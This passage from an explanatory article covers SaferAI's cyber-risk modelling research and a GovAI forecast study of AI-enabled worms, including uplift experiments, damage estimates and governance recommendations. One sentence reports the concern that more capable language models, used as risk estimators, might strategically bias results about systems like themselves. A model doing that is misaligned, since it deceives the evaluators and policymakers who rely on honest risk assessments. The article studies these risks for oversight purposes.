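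The baseline is also becoming harder to establish. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will have fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the only reliable way to measure AI's effect may then be an experiment that gives AI to only some participants. Such experiments could also test parts of a risk model. For example, researchers could ask novice hackers to complete one step of an attack with an unrestricted AI model, and compare their success rate with the experts' estimate for that step.

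The paper's research priorities include such partial tests, benchmarks designed for particular attack scenarios, and comparisons of different language models as estimators. The paper also raises the concern that language models would be estimating the dangers of systems much like themselves, and that more capable models might strategically bias the results.

On governance, they recommend independent evaluators, legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith, and a system that gives trusted bodies more detail than the public gets. They also warn that an organization should not provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. SaferAI both rates AI companies and advises them, so it will need to guard against this conflict of interest itself.

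### A comparison with AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied a rarer and more destructive kind of attack, the worm, which is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. Both relied on leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti argue that developing such "elite exploits" is the main obstacle to launching a similar attack.

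They described the result of an imagined experiment, in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. They then asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters how much damage would follow if anyone could use such an AI without safeguards. Participants therefore didn't have to infer the risk of real attacks from scores on benchmark puzzles, a step that troubled SaferAI's experts. However, someone would have to run a costly experiment to know when an AI has reached that level.

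In their risk model, Halstead and Righetti multiplied separate estimates of attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. The result implied that such an AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked directly about the overall risk, and those answers implied a three- to fivefold increase.

This is close to the comparison of narrow and broad questions that Kryś wanted to run. The typical expert, the typical superforecaster and the two researchers agreed on the rough size of the total risk, but respondents disagreed strongly about some of its parts, such as how willing states would be to launch a worm. This gives some support to Fabien's proposal to ask experts for the total. The support is limited because only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and all of them had received a draft of the GovAI report,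 which may have made their totals more similar.

Such forecasts can also become outdated quickly. In the survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the described level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Since Claude Mythos arrived, Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative, and they find it hard to rule out that a version of Mythos without safeguards would already reach that level.
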